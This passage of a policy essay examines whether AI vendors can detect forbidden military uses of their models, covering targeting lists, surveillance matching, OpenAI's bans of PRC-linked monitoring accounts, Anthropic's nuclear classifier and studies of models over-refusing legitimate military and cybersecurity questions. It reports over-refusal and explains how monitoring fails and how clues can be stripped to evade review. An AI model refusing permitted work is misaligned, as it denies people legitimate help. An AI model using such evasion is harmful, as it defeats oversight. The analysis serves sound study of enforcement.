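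Retellings of the Post's report differ on which program generated the proposed targets. Tillipman says it was Claude, while The Decoder attributes them to "the system", which also includes computer vision and an algorithm for ranking weapons. Claude may have chosen and ranked the sites, or it may have written up a list that other software had produced.

These reports describe a model helping people plan, not weapons firing on their own. A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human is always in the loop and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The official had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders have no way to check it. The statement also leaves unclear how much the human does.

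### One list of twelve sites

Suppose somebody attaches files on twelve sites in a hostile country and asks a model to rank the sites by military importance and give the coordinates of each. The model puts an air defence radar first, because aircraft can't safely reach the other eleven until it is gone. It puts a command bunker second and a fuel depot third, and explains each ranking in a sentence.

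A staff college could use that list in a war game, with an instructor playing the enemy. An intelligence analyst could use it to estimate which sites the enemy will defend most heavily. A military lawyer might need it too, because the law of war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage, and the lawyer can't weigh the two without knowing how much each site matters. One commander might spend an afternoon on the list, ask why the fourth site ranks so high, and remove a bridge that refugees are using, while another officer might approve all twelve sites in forty seconds because the next list is waiting.

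The first four uses are permitted on any reading of the limit. The fifth is doubtful. A person approved the strikes, and the Pentagon could call this human control. Under the framework that Alex Turner drafted, that approval could fail because nobody can evaluate a target in just over three seconds. If the headquarters removed the officer and sent the list straight to the launchers, almost everyone would call it a breach.

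The request and the answer can be identical in all five settings. Some real requests would contain clues to the setting. War games often use invented countries, and a lawyer might add a question about a nearby hospital. But a war game can also use real sites, since its purpose may be to rehearse for a real war. The difference between the careful commander and the hurried officer arises after the model has answered, so their records may be the same, in which case no test of the text can tell them apart.

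The same exchange can be used in two settings. A planner might ask for the list on Monday for an exercise, and a colleague might paste it into a strike order on Thursday. The log would contain only one request, and no way of classifying it could be correct for both uses.

The text might still help because, although an approval on Thursday can't affect a request made on Monday, the habits of a headquarters can affect both. An office that approves targets in seconds probably asks for longer lists, attaches thinner files, and rarely asks the model follow-up questions. The commander who wondered about the fourth site, by contrast, may well have sent somebody to ask about it. If such habits are regular enough, the two kinds of office can be told apart over many exchanges. Finding out would require logs from offices whose approval practices somebody had independently observed.

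In 2026 Anthropic caught a user doing targeting work, in circumstances that made it easier to recognise. *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) describes a user who had Claude help build software for tracking American warships from public sources. The resulting "targeting handbooks" included a roster of personnel taken from photo captions, transponder identifiers for ships and aircraft, and scripts for querying commercial satellite images. Anthropic banned the account. According to *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (IANS, 2026), it remained unclear whether anybody used the material in an Iranian operation.

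Anthropic didn't need to know what happened afterwards, because that user wasn't permitted to do any part of the project. An American naval security officer might compile nearly the same handbook to find out what information the fleet gives away. The handbook was forbidden largely because of who was compiling it, and that clue is missing when the customer is the Pentagon, whose staff are entitled to do targeting. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about biology, where it thought a classifier could not reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work. Its remedy was to offer the most advanced capabilities only to trusted users, which doesn't help enforce a usage limit on a customer already accepted as trusted.

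### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the official rule most likely to help a reviewer decide whether forty seconds is enough. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, the weapon can select and attack targets without further operator input, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive doesn't ban such weapons. It calls for designs that allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define that phrase.

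Besides giving no number, the phrase doesn't require judgment about each target. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of coast and switches on a weapon that will attack any missile launcher appearing there in the next six hours. The commander has arguably exercised judgment over the use of force, although no person ever looked at the launcher. And because the requirement applies to design, a weapon could satisfy it by giving its operator a clear screen and enough time, even if the operator ignores both. According to the Pentagon's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a separate provision requires commanders and operators to act within the law of war and with appropriate care, but a reviewer would again have to decide what "appropriate" means.

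The human judgment requirement may not cover the list of twelve sites. It appears to be about weapons, and a model that ranks sites doesn't attack any of them. If an officer approves the list and a crew fires ordinary missiles, no autonomous weapon seems to have been involved, even if the officer read little or none of it.

Inspecting the weapon might not settle the matter either. The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". An inspector would find the same hardware and software whichever way a unit used the weapon.

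The directive may also change soon. The law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision curtailed human judgment or shortened testing.

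The deadline fell in early September. No revised directive was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. That is not certain, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted. Congress could set a firmer standard. A Senate committee approved detailed rules in the summer, but the House version defers more to the Pentagon, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the prospects for final passage uncertain.

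### Signals outside the text

A reviewer would have to look at how an office uses the model, because neither the wording of the exchange nor the directive settles the question. Four signals seem most useful.

| Signal | Where a reviewer could find it | How permitted work could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A program sends the requests, with no person typing | Log: type of account, timing, repeated templates | Automatic functions that summarise reports overnight |
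| The output is in a format that a weapon's software reads | Exchange for the format; configuration for where the output goes | Simulations, or planning software that waits for a signature |
| Each approver handles many targets | Log for the number of targets; duty rosters or approval records for the number of people | Staff studied the sites weeks earlier |
| Little time passes between output and action | Log for the time of the output; strike records for the time of the attack | Missile defence, or a target that a commander had already approved |

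The first signal, that a machine sent the request, is weak. Palantir sells tools for building functions and assistants that call a model automatically, and in one demonstration described by CSIS, an assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Machine-sent requests are routine on such a platform, so a reviewer could use them to choose which exchanges to examine more closely but could infer little else from them.

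The format of a model's output is better evidence when the reviewer also has the configuration, which shows whether the output goes straight to a launcher with no approval step. A block of coordinates, altitudes and weapon codes may be meant for a person rather than a machine, because people also use fixed formats to avoid errors from retyping coordinates by hand. A plain English list may still reach a launcher without approval, since another program could easily convert it.

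The volume of targets in Iran can mislead because the time available to consider each one depends on how many officers were approving them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but ten officers approving in parallel would each have had over 14 minutes per target, and two would each have had just under three. Planners had also probably prepared much of the first day's list well before the war. The number of approvers is not public, and it would not appear in a log of exchanges with the model. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up, an informed opinion that a reviewer with the duty rosters could test.

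The time between output and action can rule out a long review, but it can't prove that one took place. If a missile launches five seconds after the model names a site, nobody spent an hour studying that output. If the launch comes a week later, the output may have sat unread until somebody approved it in a hurry. Even the five-second launch could be permitted, because a ship under missile attack has to respond at once, or because a commander may have approved the site the day before.

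Maven could make both measurements easier because users order strikes in the same program that shows them the target. The platform could record when the target appeared, which officer opened the file and when the officer approved the strike. The logs held by the model's vendor would end with the model's output, so a reviewer who wants to know whether anybody exercised judgment needs Palantir's records, or the Pentagon's, more than another classifier.

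### Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

OpenAI defends its own weapons limit largely by avoiding these difficulties. It relies on supplying the model only from the cloud, but Astral Codex Ten replied that a cloud-based model could still steer a weapon remotely.

Both sides take directing a weapon to mean steering it, and OpenAI has a reasonable case on that reading. Boaz Barak, the OpenAI safety researcher, argued shortly after the deal that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, and that this requires a model on board. He also thought general-purpose language models were extremely ill-suited to directing weapons. An engineer who wanted a drone to chase a moving truck would probably choose a small, fast vision program.

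But choosing a target and steering towards it are separate jobs, and only steering can require a continuous link. A cruise missile can fly to coordinates loaded before launch. A model in the cloud could rank the twelve sites, a program could pass the coordinates to the launchers, and each missile could fly to its target without contacting the model again, so jamming its radio link would make no difference. If no person approved the list, the model and the missiles together would have selected and engaged targets without an operator, even though the model ran in a data centre. Maven already joins the stages from detection to the order to strike, with a person giving the order. In an arrangement of that kind, human control of the weapon depends on the approval step and has little to do with where the model runs.

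Barak said that autonomous weapons were not really a "live issue" under the agreement. He argued that the Pentagon buys weapons rather than developing them, and that it has no inherent incentive to deploy something unreliable, whereas any government may be tempted to spy on its citizens to stay in power. But he expected that OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, and he wanted very extensive testing before that happened.

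The point about buying weapons is weak, because a buyer can specify what it wants and pay a contractor to connect it. The point about incentives is stronger, but it weakens once models become reliable enough to be tempting. The Pentagon's interest in autonomous weapons has also grown since he wrote. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on September 30 to bring together and improve military drone operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the command. These developments don't show that anyone plans to connect a cloud language model to a launcher, but they make it harder to dismiss the limit as one that nobody will test.

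Cloud-only deployment still helps a reviewer, because every request must go to a data centre, where the operator can record it, and every output must return through software that somebody can inspect. A reviewer could trace each route from the model to a weapon, confirm that it stops at a person, and repeat the inspection whenever a contractor changes the software.

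## Recognising domestic surveillance

The military analyses people for some purposes that no vendor has objected to, such as catching foreign spies and deciding which of its staff to trust with secrets. Amodei said Anthropic supported AI in lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and objected only to mass domestic surveillance. Counterintelligence often involves looking closely at Americans whom a foreign government may have recruited, so an American's name in the log does not by itself indicate a breach.

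Whether an analysis is permitted or forbidden depends mostly on four facts: whether the subject is a U.S. person, whether investigators already had a reason to look at that person individually, how the government got the data, and how many other people it is treating the same way. An exchange with a language model can easily omit all four.

### What the file leaves out

Most tables of people have no column for citizenship. A hotel's guest list has names and dates, and phone location records often have no names, only a device number with coordinates and times. Under Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence gathering, U.S. persons include citizens and foreigners whom the agency *knows* to be permanent residents. Whether a green card holder counts therefore depends partly on what the agency has already learned about him, which may be in a different database.

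A classifier could use places and names to guess whether someone is American. A home address in Ohio is decent evidence, but a name is poor evidence. A classifier that treated an Arabic name as a sign that someone is foreign would tend to miss surveillance of Arab Americans, who have as much right to the limit's protection as other Americans.

The request may also be the same whether or not the person was already under investigation. EFF gives the example of an agency inferring that someone belongs to a particular mosque because he visited its website, followed its social media accounts and was nearby during services. An investigator with a court order might want to make that inference about one suspect, while another office might want to make it about everyone in the city. The case file that would distinguish the two uses is on another system, and the investigator has no particular reason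 to include it in the prompt.

According to EFF, the Defense Department acquires location, social media and web browsing data from companies. Bought data is hard to spot because it looks like any other data. A row of location data gives a device, a place and a time, whether the agency bought it from a broker or copied it from a seized phone. A reviewer who sees the model query a broker's file knows the source. But agencies combine bought records with their own, and the tool call then names only the merged database. The reviewer can identify the source of a record only if the engineer who merged the tables kept a column for it.

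A request usually covers one person, and its text does not show whether the office made it once or repeated it for every driver in the state. The volume of requests might eventually reveal mass surveillance, but that depends on error rates, discussed later.

### Collection, surveillance and bought data

The law permits some handling of Americans' data that most people would call surveillance, so a reviewer needs to know roughly what is legal and what isn't.

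According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the rule on incidental collection, an agency may not set out to gather Americans' communications in bulk, but it may keep those it picks up while pursuing foreigners. An agency that taps an undersea cable for al-Qaeda's messages could end up with data on millions of Americans. It may then search that data for a particular person, such as a suspected spy, but may not go through it wholesale. A log full of Americans' emails could therefore come from lawful work.

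The Pentagon's rules are in its Manual 5240.01, which took effect in August 2016. They also bind the National Security Agency, whose *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces the whole manual with the agency's name written in. When the manual came out, Robyn Greene of the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America objected that it approved a way of tapping international cables that allowed "really widescale incidental collection" of Americans' information, even if only briefly (Defense One, 2016).

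The manual also changed the meaning of "collection". According to Techdirt's *Pentagon Issues First Update To Domestic Surveillance Guidelines In 35 Years*, the earlier version counted information as collected only once the Pentagon officially accepted it for use, so data could sit on a government computer without being "collected". Since 2016, information has counted as collected when an intelligence component receives it. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command calls collection a key term because it triggers the protections for Americans, including time limits on keeping their data.

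Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, says that the government uses "collecting" only to mean searching a database, which is how a Director of National Intelligence could deny under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. That testimony dates from 2013, and this definition seems to be out of date for the Pentagon's agencies, including the NSA.

The new definition protects Americans earlier but does little to help a reviewer, because the agency has normally received the data long before anyone gives it to a model. The Department of Defense's annex on signals intelligence (2021) lists collection, processing, querying, retention and dissemination separately. A model that summarises stored messages is presumably processing or querying them, so a usage limit that banned only "collection" would miss most of what a language model does.

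"Surveillance" also has a narrow official meaning. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) defines "electronic surveillance" roughly as using a device to acquire private communications or other information. Reading a table that the agency bought from a broker doesn't fit that definition. In the OpenAI contract language that EFF quotes, the sentence banning domestic surveillance cites FISA, so a government lawyer could argue for the narrow meaning. But the next sentence extends the ban to deliberate monitoring through commercially acquired data, which suggests that the parties meant something broader.

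Without such a clause, there are few legal limits on the use of bought data. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that letting AI analyse massive amounts of bought data could in effect be mass surveillance of Americans, which no law currently prohibits. Astral Codex Ten names certain phone location records as the main exception, because of a 2018 Supreme Court decision, *Carpenter v. United States*. Even that exception is doubtful, because the case concerned records that investigators had made phone companies hand over, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers concluded that it did not stop the agency from buying location data.

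A contract can also exclude work based on the law that authorises it. A researcher at OpenAI said that the company's head of national security partnerships had told him its contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which generally governs covert intelligence gathering. Military operations generally come under Title 10. But Nolan notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency works under both, and that legal scholars find the two increasingly hard to separate. An analyst who traces a foreign official's contacts might be working under either title, and the request may not show which.

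### What the Pentagon says it wants

The Pentagon says it does not seek to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance is already illegal. On that view, the limit adds nothing, and the only question left is who makes the rules.

The denial may well be sincere, but what it rules out depends on how the government defines its terms. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching its databases wholesale and has milder terms for building them. An agency could hold purchased records on millions of Americans, look people up one at a time, and truthfully say that it conducts no mass surveillance in that sense. AI agents make this distinction harder to apply because they can look up one person after another until they have covered the whole database. It isn't obvious whether that counts as a million targeted searches or one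 wholesale search, and a reviewer who read any single exchange would see a targeted search.

In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that using language models on foreign intelligence erodes the rules that protect Americans. In a companion piece, *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), she warns that access to commercial models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. This second warning is about what the Pentagon could do, so the Pentagon could accept it and still deny any plan to do it.

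Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, suggests that intelligence agencies might need some of the analysis that worries these critics to identify genuine threats from publicly available information. He is a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, and he makes this argument despite distrusting the current administration. He wants Congress to decide how much automated surveillance is appropriate.

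His point is strong because finding the one person threatening to attack a base requires reading posts by many people who aren't. A limit on how many people's posts a model may read would prevent that search. The office could still search if the limit applied instead to whom it may then profile, but the reviewer would have to see how everyone else's posts were handled afterwards, and some of that handling may take place outside the model.

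### Matching names across two tables

Suppose an office has two tables. Table A lists 3,000 people by name and date of birth. Table B holds several million travel bookings that the office bought from a data broker. The office asks the model to find everyone in A who appears in B, allowing for different spellings, and to write a short summary of each match. An ordinary database program can do most of the matching. The model writes the summaries and helps with doubtful cases, such as whether Mohammed al-Hassan and Muhamad Alhassan, born on the same day, are the same man.

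Three offices might give the model this task.

| Who is in table A | Why the office wants their travel | What in the files might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected foreign fighters, from a captured roster | To learn who has gone back to the war | Aliases, foreign home towns, a column for rank |
| Staff with security clearances | To find foreign trips that they did not report | Employee numbers, a column of reported trips |
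| People who attended a protest in an American city | To learn who travels to protests, and with whom | The file's name, the date of the rally, home addresses |

One of the summaries might record that a man flew to Istanbul on May 3, returned on May 19 and shared his booking with another passenger. Any of the three offices could have produced it. The first does foreign intelligence, the second does routine personnel security, and the third does what most people have in mind when they object to mass surveillance.

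The staff list and the protest list are the hardest pair to separate. Both cover thousands of people, mostly Americans, and involve the same purchased data. Only the staff agreed to background checks, when they applied for their clearances, but their consent forms are in a personnel system that the model does not have access to. A classifier that checked for Americans, purchased data and large numbers of people would flag both offices.

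Careless labelling could expose the third office. A reviewer would notice a file called "rally attendees", a column recording how close each phone came to the speakers' platform, or an instruction to note which people organise events. Even these would not be quite conclusive, because investigators might run the same match to find a gunman who had fired at a base's gate during a demonstration.

Someone can remove the clues in a minute by renaming the file "list A" and deleting every column except name and date of birth. The same instruction works just as well, because matching requires only those two columns. A bare file isn't evidence of concealment, either. Engineers who build one matching tool for many offices will naturally give its inputs neutral labels, and an office that takes privacy seriously may replace names with numbers before the model sees them.

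Some clues are harder to remove because the model needs them to do the work. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical model that reads every message in a large database and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Older software could search for a dissident's name, and people could avoid detection by not writing it. A language model can search by meaning, but its instructions have to describe what counts as loyalty, and a reviewer can read that description. The text is therefore likely to reveal more when an office has the model judge people than when the model only matches and summarises. The office could still ask for neutral details, such as the organisations each person mentions, and calculate the score in other software. A later section examines this and other ways of dividing a task.

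The origin of table A would be the most useful evidence for the matching task. If a reviewer could trace the table to a captured roster, a personnel system or a set of phones near a rally, most of the doubt would disappear. The platform would have to keep a record of that origin with the file, because the names and dates don't show it.

### What exposed users of ChatGPT

Text sometimes reveals surveillance. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI published several cases in which it banned ChatGPT accounts, apparently linked to China, whose users had asked for help monitoring people.

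One case closely resembles the matching example. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when certain people travelled. The user called it a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority that the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. Under a neutral title, the proposal might have passed for border security. Another user asked for project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook and other platforms for ethnic, religious and political content, and said it was for a government client.

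Other users revealed their purpose because they had to tell buyers what their product did. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts that had ChatGPT write sales pitches for an "Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool looked for online calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had reached agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. Another account in the group asked for help with what appeared to be the tool's code, which would probably have been harder to interpret without the pitches.

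Vocabulary was the main clue in a case from June 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked for a concept for a system that would automatically scrape "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, download their videos for analysis and send risk notifications. They also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and police incidents, using terms that OpenAI associated with China's public security system. OpenAI still could not establish which institution they worked for. Its model gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and nothing on how to collect it.

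The user who disclosed the most was linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on the campaign and asked for help polishing it. Other reports from this user described 300 operators in one province and the use of AI to monitor and profile targets. The operators apparently did that work mainly with locally run models, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, although OpenAI could not confirm this. If the account is accurate, the refusal did not prevent the campaign, and OpenAI learned of it only because the user asked for help with editing.

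OpenAI saw people describing surveillance but rarely saw them carrying it out. It said that users who wanted tools for large-scale monitoring typically asked for designs or promotional material rather than for the monitoring itself. It also found no sign that anyone had run the "Peer Review" tool on its models. These cases are good evidence that people state their purpose when they write proposals and progress reports, but much weaker evidence that a reviewer could recognise the purpose of 3,000 travel summaries.

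OpenAI also chose these cases from the accounts it had caught, and it was less likely to catch users who kept their purpose out of the text. It has not said how many similar accounts it examined and cleared.

Another case in the February 2026 report suggests that forbidden use is much harder to recognise when the request is ordinary. Some users asked for information about Americans, including hosts at the broadcaster Voice of America, and for emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI conceded that the requests sometimes resembled plausible recruitment. The emails followed a familiar pattern in foreign spies' approaches, with flattery, vague work and a quick move to another platform. But part of OpenAI's case did not come from the wording of the requests. The supposed employer was in Hong Kong, while the users wrote in the simplified characters of mainland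 China, worked mainland office hours and hid their location.

### The same words from a military customer

Much of this evidence would be useless for detecting forbidden uses by the Pentagon. OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from China, so a hidden location and Chinese office hours were suspicious regardless of what the users asked for. On a classified American network, all users are supposed to have access, and government vocabulary is normal. An analyst protecting an overseas base might ask for a system that watches "key persons", meaning the leaders of a militia, and sends risk notifications.

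OpenAI also didn't have to decide whether the users had broken American surveillance law. It could ban an account for breaching its own policies, and if it made a mistake, a stranger would lose a chatbot account. A vendor that accused a military office of domestic surveillance would need to show the office that the people being monitored were Americans and that no exception applied. The office would be a customer with its own lawyers and a strong interest in the answer.

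The log may also lack the kind of writing that exposed the ChatGPT users, who used a public chatbot as an office assistant for pitches, proposals and reports to their superiors. A military office might run its matching through a fixed template on one platform and write its reports elsewhere, with another vendor's model or with no model. If it uses one platform for both, a reviewer should probably search for proposals and progress reports before reading any summaries, because an office writing to its superiors has to explain whom it is watching and why.

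## Recognising weapons work

A request to match two lists of names has many innocent explanations, but a request from a member of the public for help designing a nuclear weapon has almost none, because the few people with a legitimate reason to ask mostly work for governments. The weapons limit in the 2026 dispute concerns control over firing and doesn't obviously cover design. However, OpenAI and its competitors forbid the public to use their models to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

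Nuclear weapon design also has a distinctive vocabulary, which lets a classifier identify the subject but doesn't by itself show that a question is forbidden. A classifier could easily learn to recognise questions about heart surgery, but nearly everyone who asks them is a surgeon, a student or a patient. The subject is evidence of wrongdoing only when few people ask about it for innocent reasons. On a public chatbot, weapon design makes up a tiny share of permitted use and nearly all of one kind of forbidden use, so a test could in principle separate that kind from permitted use almost perfectly.

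### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a classifier to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, which draw on much of the same physics. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear warheads, and announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

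The NNSA knew which questions were worrying but could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. As Anthropic describes the process, NNSA staff first spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that people outside the classified system could read, and the company turned it into a real-time classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the intended labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

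The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

The make-up of the test follows from these three figures. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, and the mistakes came to 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of harmful ones. Harmful prompts therefore made up about 73 per cent of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2), which leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts out of 300. Having no false alarms in 80 tries is encouraging, but by a standard rule of thumb the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 80, or nearly 4 per cent. The difference between zero and 4 per cent matters a great deal on a service with millions of harmless conversations, as the next section shows.

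Real conversations were also harder to judge than the artificial ones. Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussion of current events. This suggests that the number of innocent people who sound suspicious can rise within days, so a false alarm rate measured in a quiet month may be too low for a crisis.

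In one unplanned test, the classifier flagged the dangerous-looking prompts sent by Anthropic employees who were probing the company's models for weaknesses and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial set because the employees hadn't written the prompts with this classifier in mind. But they were trying to look dangerous, which a real weapons designer would probably avoid. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no rates. A detection rate would be hard to produce because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

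### The same questions inside a weapons laboratory

The NNSA helped build this classifier, but its own laboratories are among the places where the classifier would work worst. A physicist who maintains ageing warheads asks about weapon design every day. An analyst who assesses a foreign arsenal asks many of the same questions that country's engineers would ask, because the analyst has to work out what they would need to know.

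Suppose that 60 per cent of a laboratory's permitted exchanges concerned weapon design. If the classifier caught these as reliably as it caught the harmful test prompts, it would flag about 57 per cent of all the laboratory's permitted exchanges. It would flag the same share of exchanges from an employee who was gathering secrets for a foreign government but asked the same mix of questions as her colleagues. The classifier would still identify the subject correctly, but the subject would not help distinguish her exchanges from theirs.

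A commercial model could plausibly be used in this setting. According to Axios, Anthropic's work with the NNSA began as an effort to find safe ways to deploy Claude in top secret environments. Anthropic has since described a wider partnership with the Department of Energy, in which Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research.

A reviewer inside the laboratory would have to rely on other facts, such as which programme the employee belongs to and whether she opened files her work didn't call for. Investigators looking for spies ordinarily check such facts, and they can check most of them without reading the exchanges.

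### Conventional arms

Conventional weapons work overlaps with civilian engineering even outside laboratories. Software that holds a small drone steady in gusts is useful both for inspecting power lines and for dropping grenades. Airliner engines and missiles both need materials that survive great heat. Ships, mining vehicles and guided bombs must all track their position when satellite signals fail. A classifier that flagged questions about these problems on a public service would mostly flag civilian engineers.

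On a military network, the classifier would flag military engineers, who are normally entitled to design weapons. Weapons work is easy to recognise there, but recognising it does little to identify forbidden uses, because such work is the customer's ordinary business and the usage limit permits most of it.

The published OpenAI clause on autonomous weapons provides only that the system will not "independently direct" them. An engineer who has the model write tracking software for such a weapon is using it to help build the weapon, not to direct it, so the clause seems not to cover this work. A broader limit that covered development would be hard to apply, because the Pentagon classes some weapons as semi-autonomous by intended use alone. The engineer's code could therefore be identical for an autonomous weapon and a semi-autonomous one, and the tracking part could equally well keep a camera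 pointed at a cyclist.

### How often models refuse legitimate military questions

Some evidence of overlap comes from models refusing to answer. Developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful, so a refusal is a rough judgement that a single exchange is harmful. Refusing a legitimate request therefore resembles a false alarm.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 questions by US Army veterans, one of whom had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans wrote the questions without AI help, aiming for ones that soldiers often ask but that a model would probably refuse. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". A second model sorted the replies containing such phrases into flat refusals, evasive answers and cases where the tested model lacked the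 knowledge. Five of the results, given as percentages of the 221 questions, show the range.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank reply or lacked knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

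These models are older than the ones now on sale. The figures also do not estimate how often a model would refuse a typical military question, because the veterans deliberately chose awkward ones. The test included no forbidden questions for comparison. A model that refuses 95 per cent of this set might refuse forbidden requests slightly more often or exactly as often, and only the difference would show whether it can tell them apart. The spread between models suggests that developers' choices also matter a great deal, since every model received the same questions.

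FitzGerald and his colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and they conclude that the armed forces need purpose-built models. But their result wasn't especially flattering to the company, whose own 20-billion-parameter model, tuned for military work, refused 96.7 per cent of the questions.

Another result from the same study is relevant to the nuclear classifier. The team had three language models write new questions based on the veterans' questions and kept the best-scoring 1,500. All 31 models answered a larger share of these than of the originals. Command R+ went from 17.5 per cent to 69.3 per cent. Questions written by machines may be milder than those written by veterans. If so, a classifier that raises no false alarms on artificial harmless prompts could raise quite a few on real ones, which is roughly what happened to Anthropic with the news from the Middle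 East.

A second study got almost the opposite result by choosing different questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One is about what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The team checked the questions by hand to keep out violent content that might set off a safety filter. Across 21 models, the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent. Single terms, such as "engage" and "hostile intent", seemed to cause some of the refusals in questions about when soldiers may fire.

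The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because a model has less reason to refuse when it only has to pick a multiple-choice answer. But soldiers may properly ask the questions in both sets, and the models refused anywhere from almost none to almost all of them. This suggests that the models were reacting to subject and wording, which permitted and forbidden work share, rather than recognising forbidden purposes.

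Military customers have reason to want fewer refusals. A disputed draft contract that the Pentagon released to The Intercept called for models with "minimal refusal rates", wording that OpenAI says it rejected. When a model refuses less, enforcing a limit depends more on the classifier and the reviewer.

### Cybersecurity and the move to vetting

Developers have faced a similar overlap in cybersecurity, where people with innocent reasons to ask are numerous and easy to find. A security team has to look for flaws in its software in order to repair them. It often also has to prove that an attacker could exploit a flaw, because most organisations have more reported flaws than their staff can fix. An attacker would start with the same two steps.

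Models handle this overlap badly when they have only the text. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an authorised competition in which every participant was defending a network. Models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall. They refused 30.5 per cent of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of equivalent requests without such words. Telling the models that the work was authorised did not remove the effect, which is understandable because an attacker can type the same assurance.

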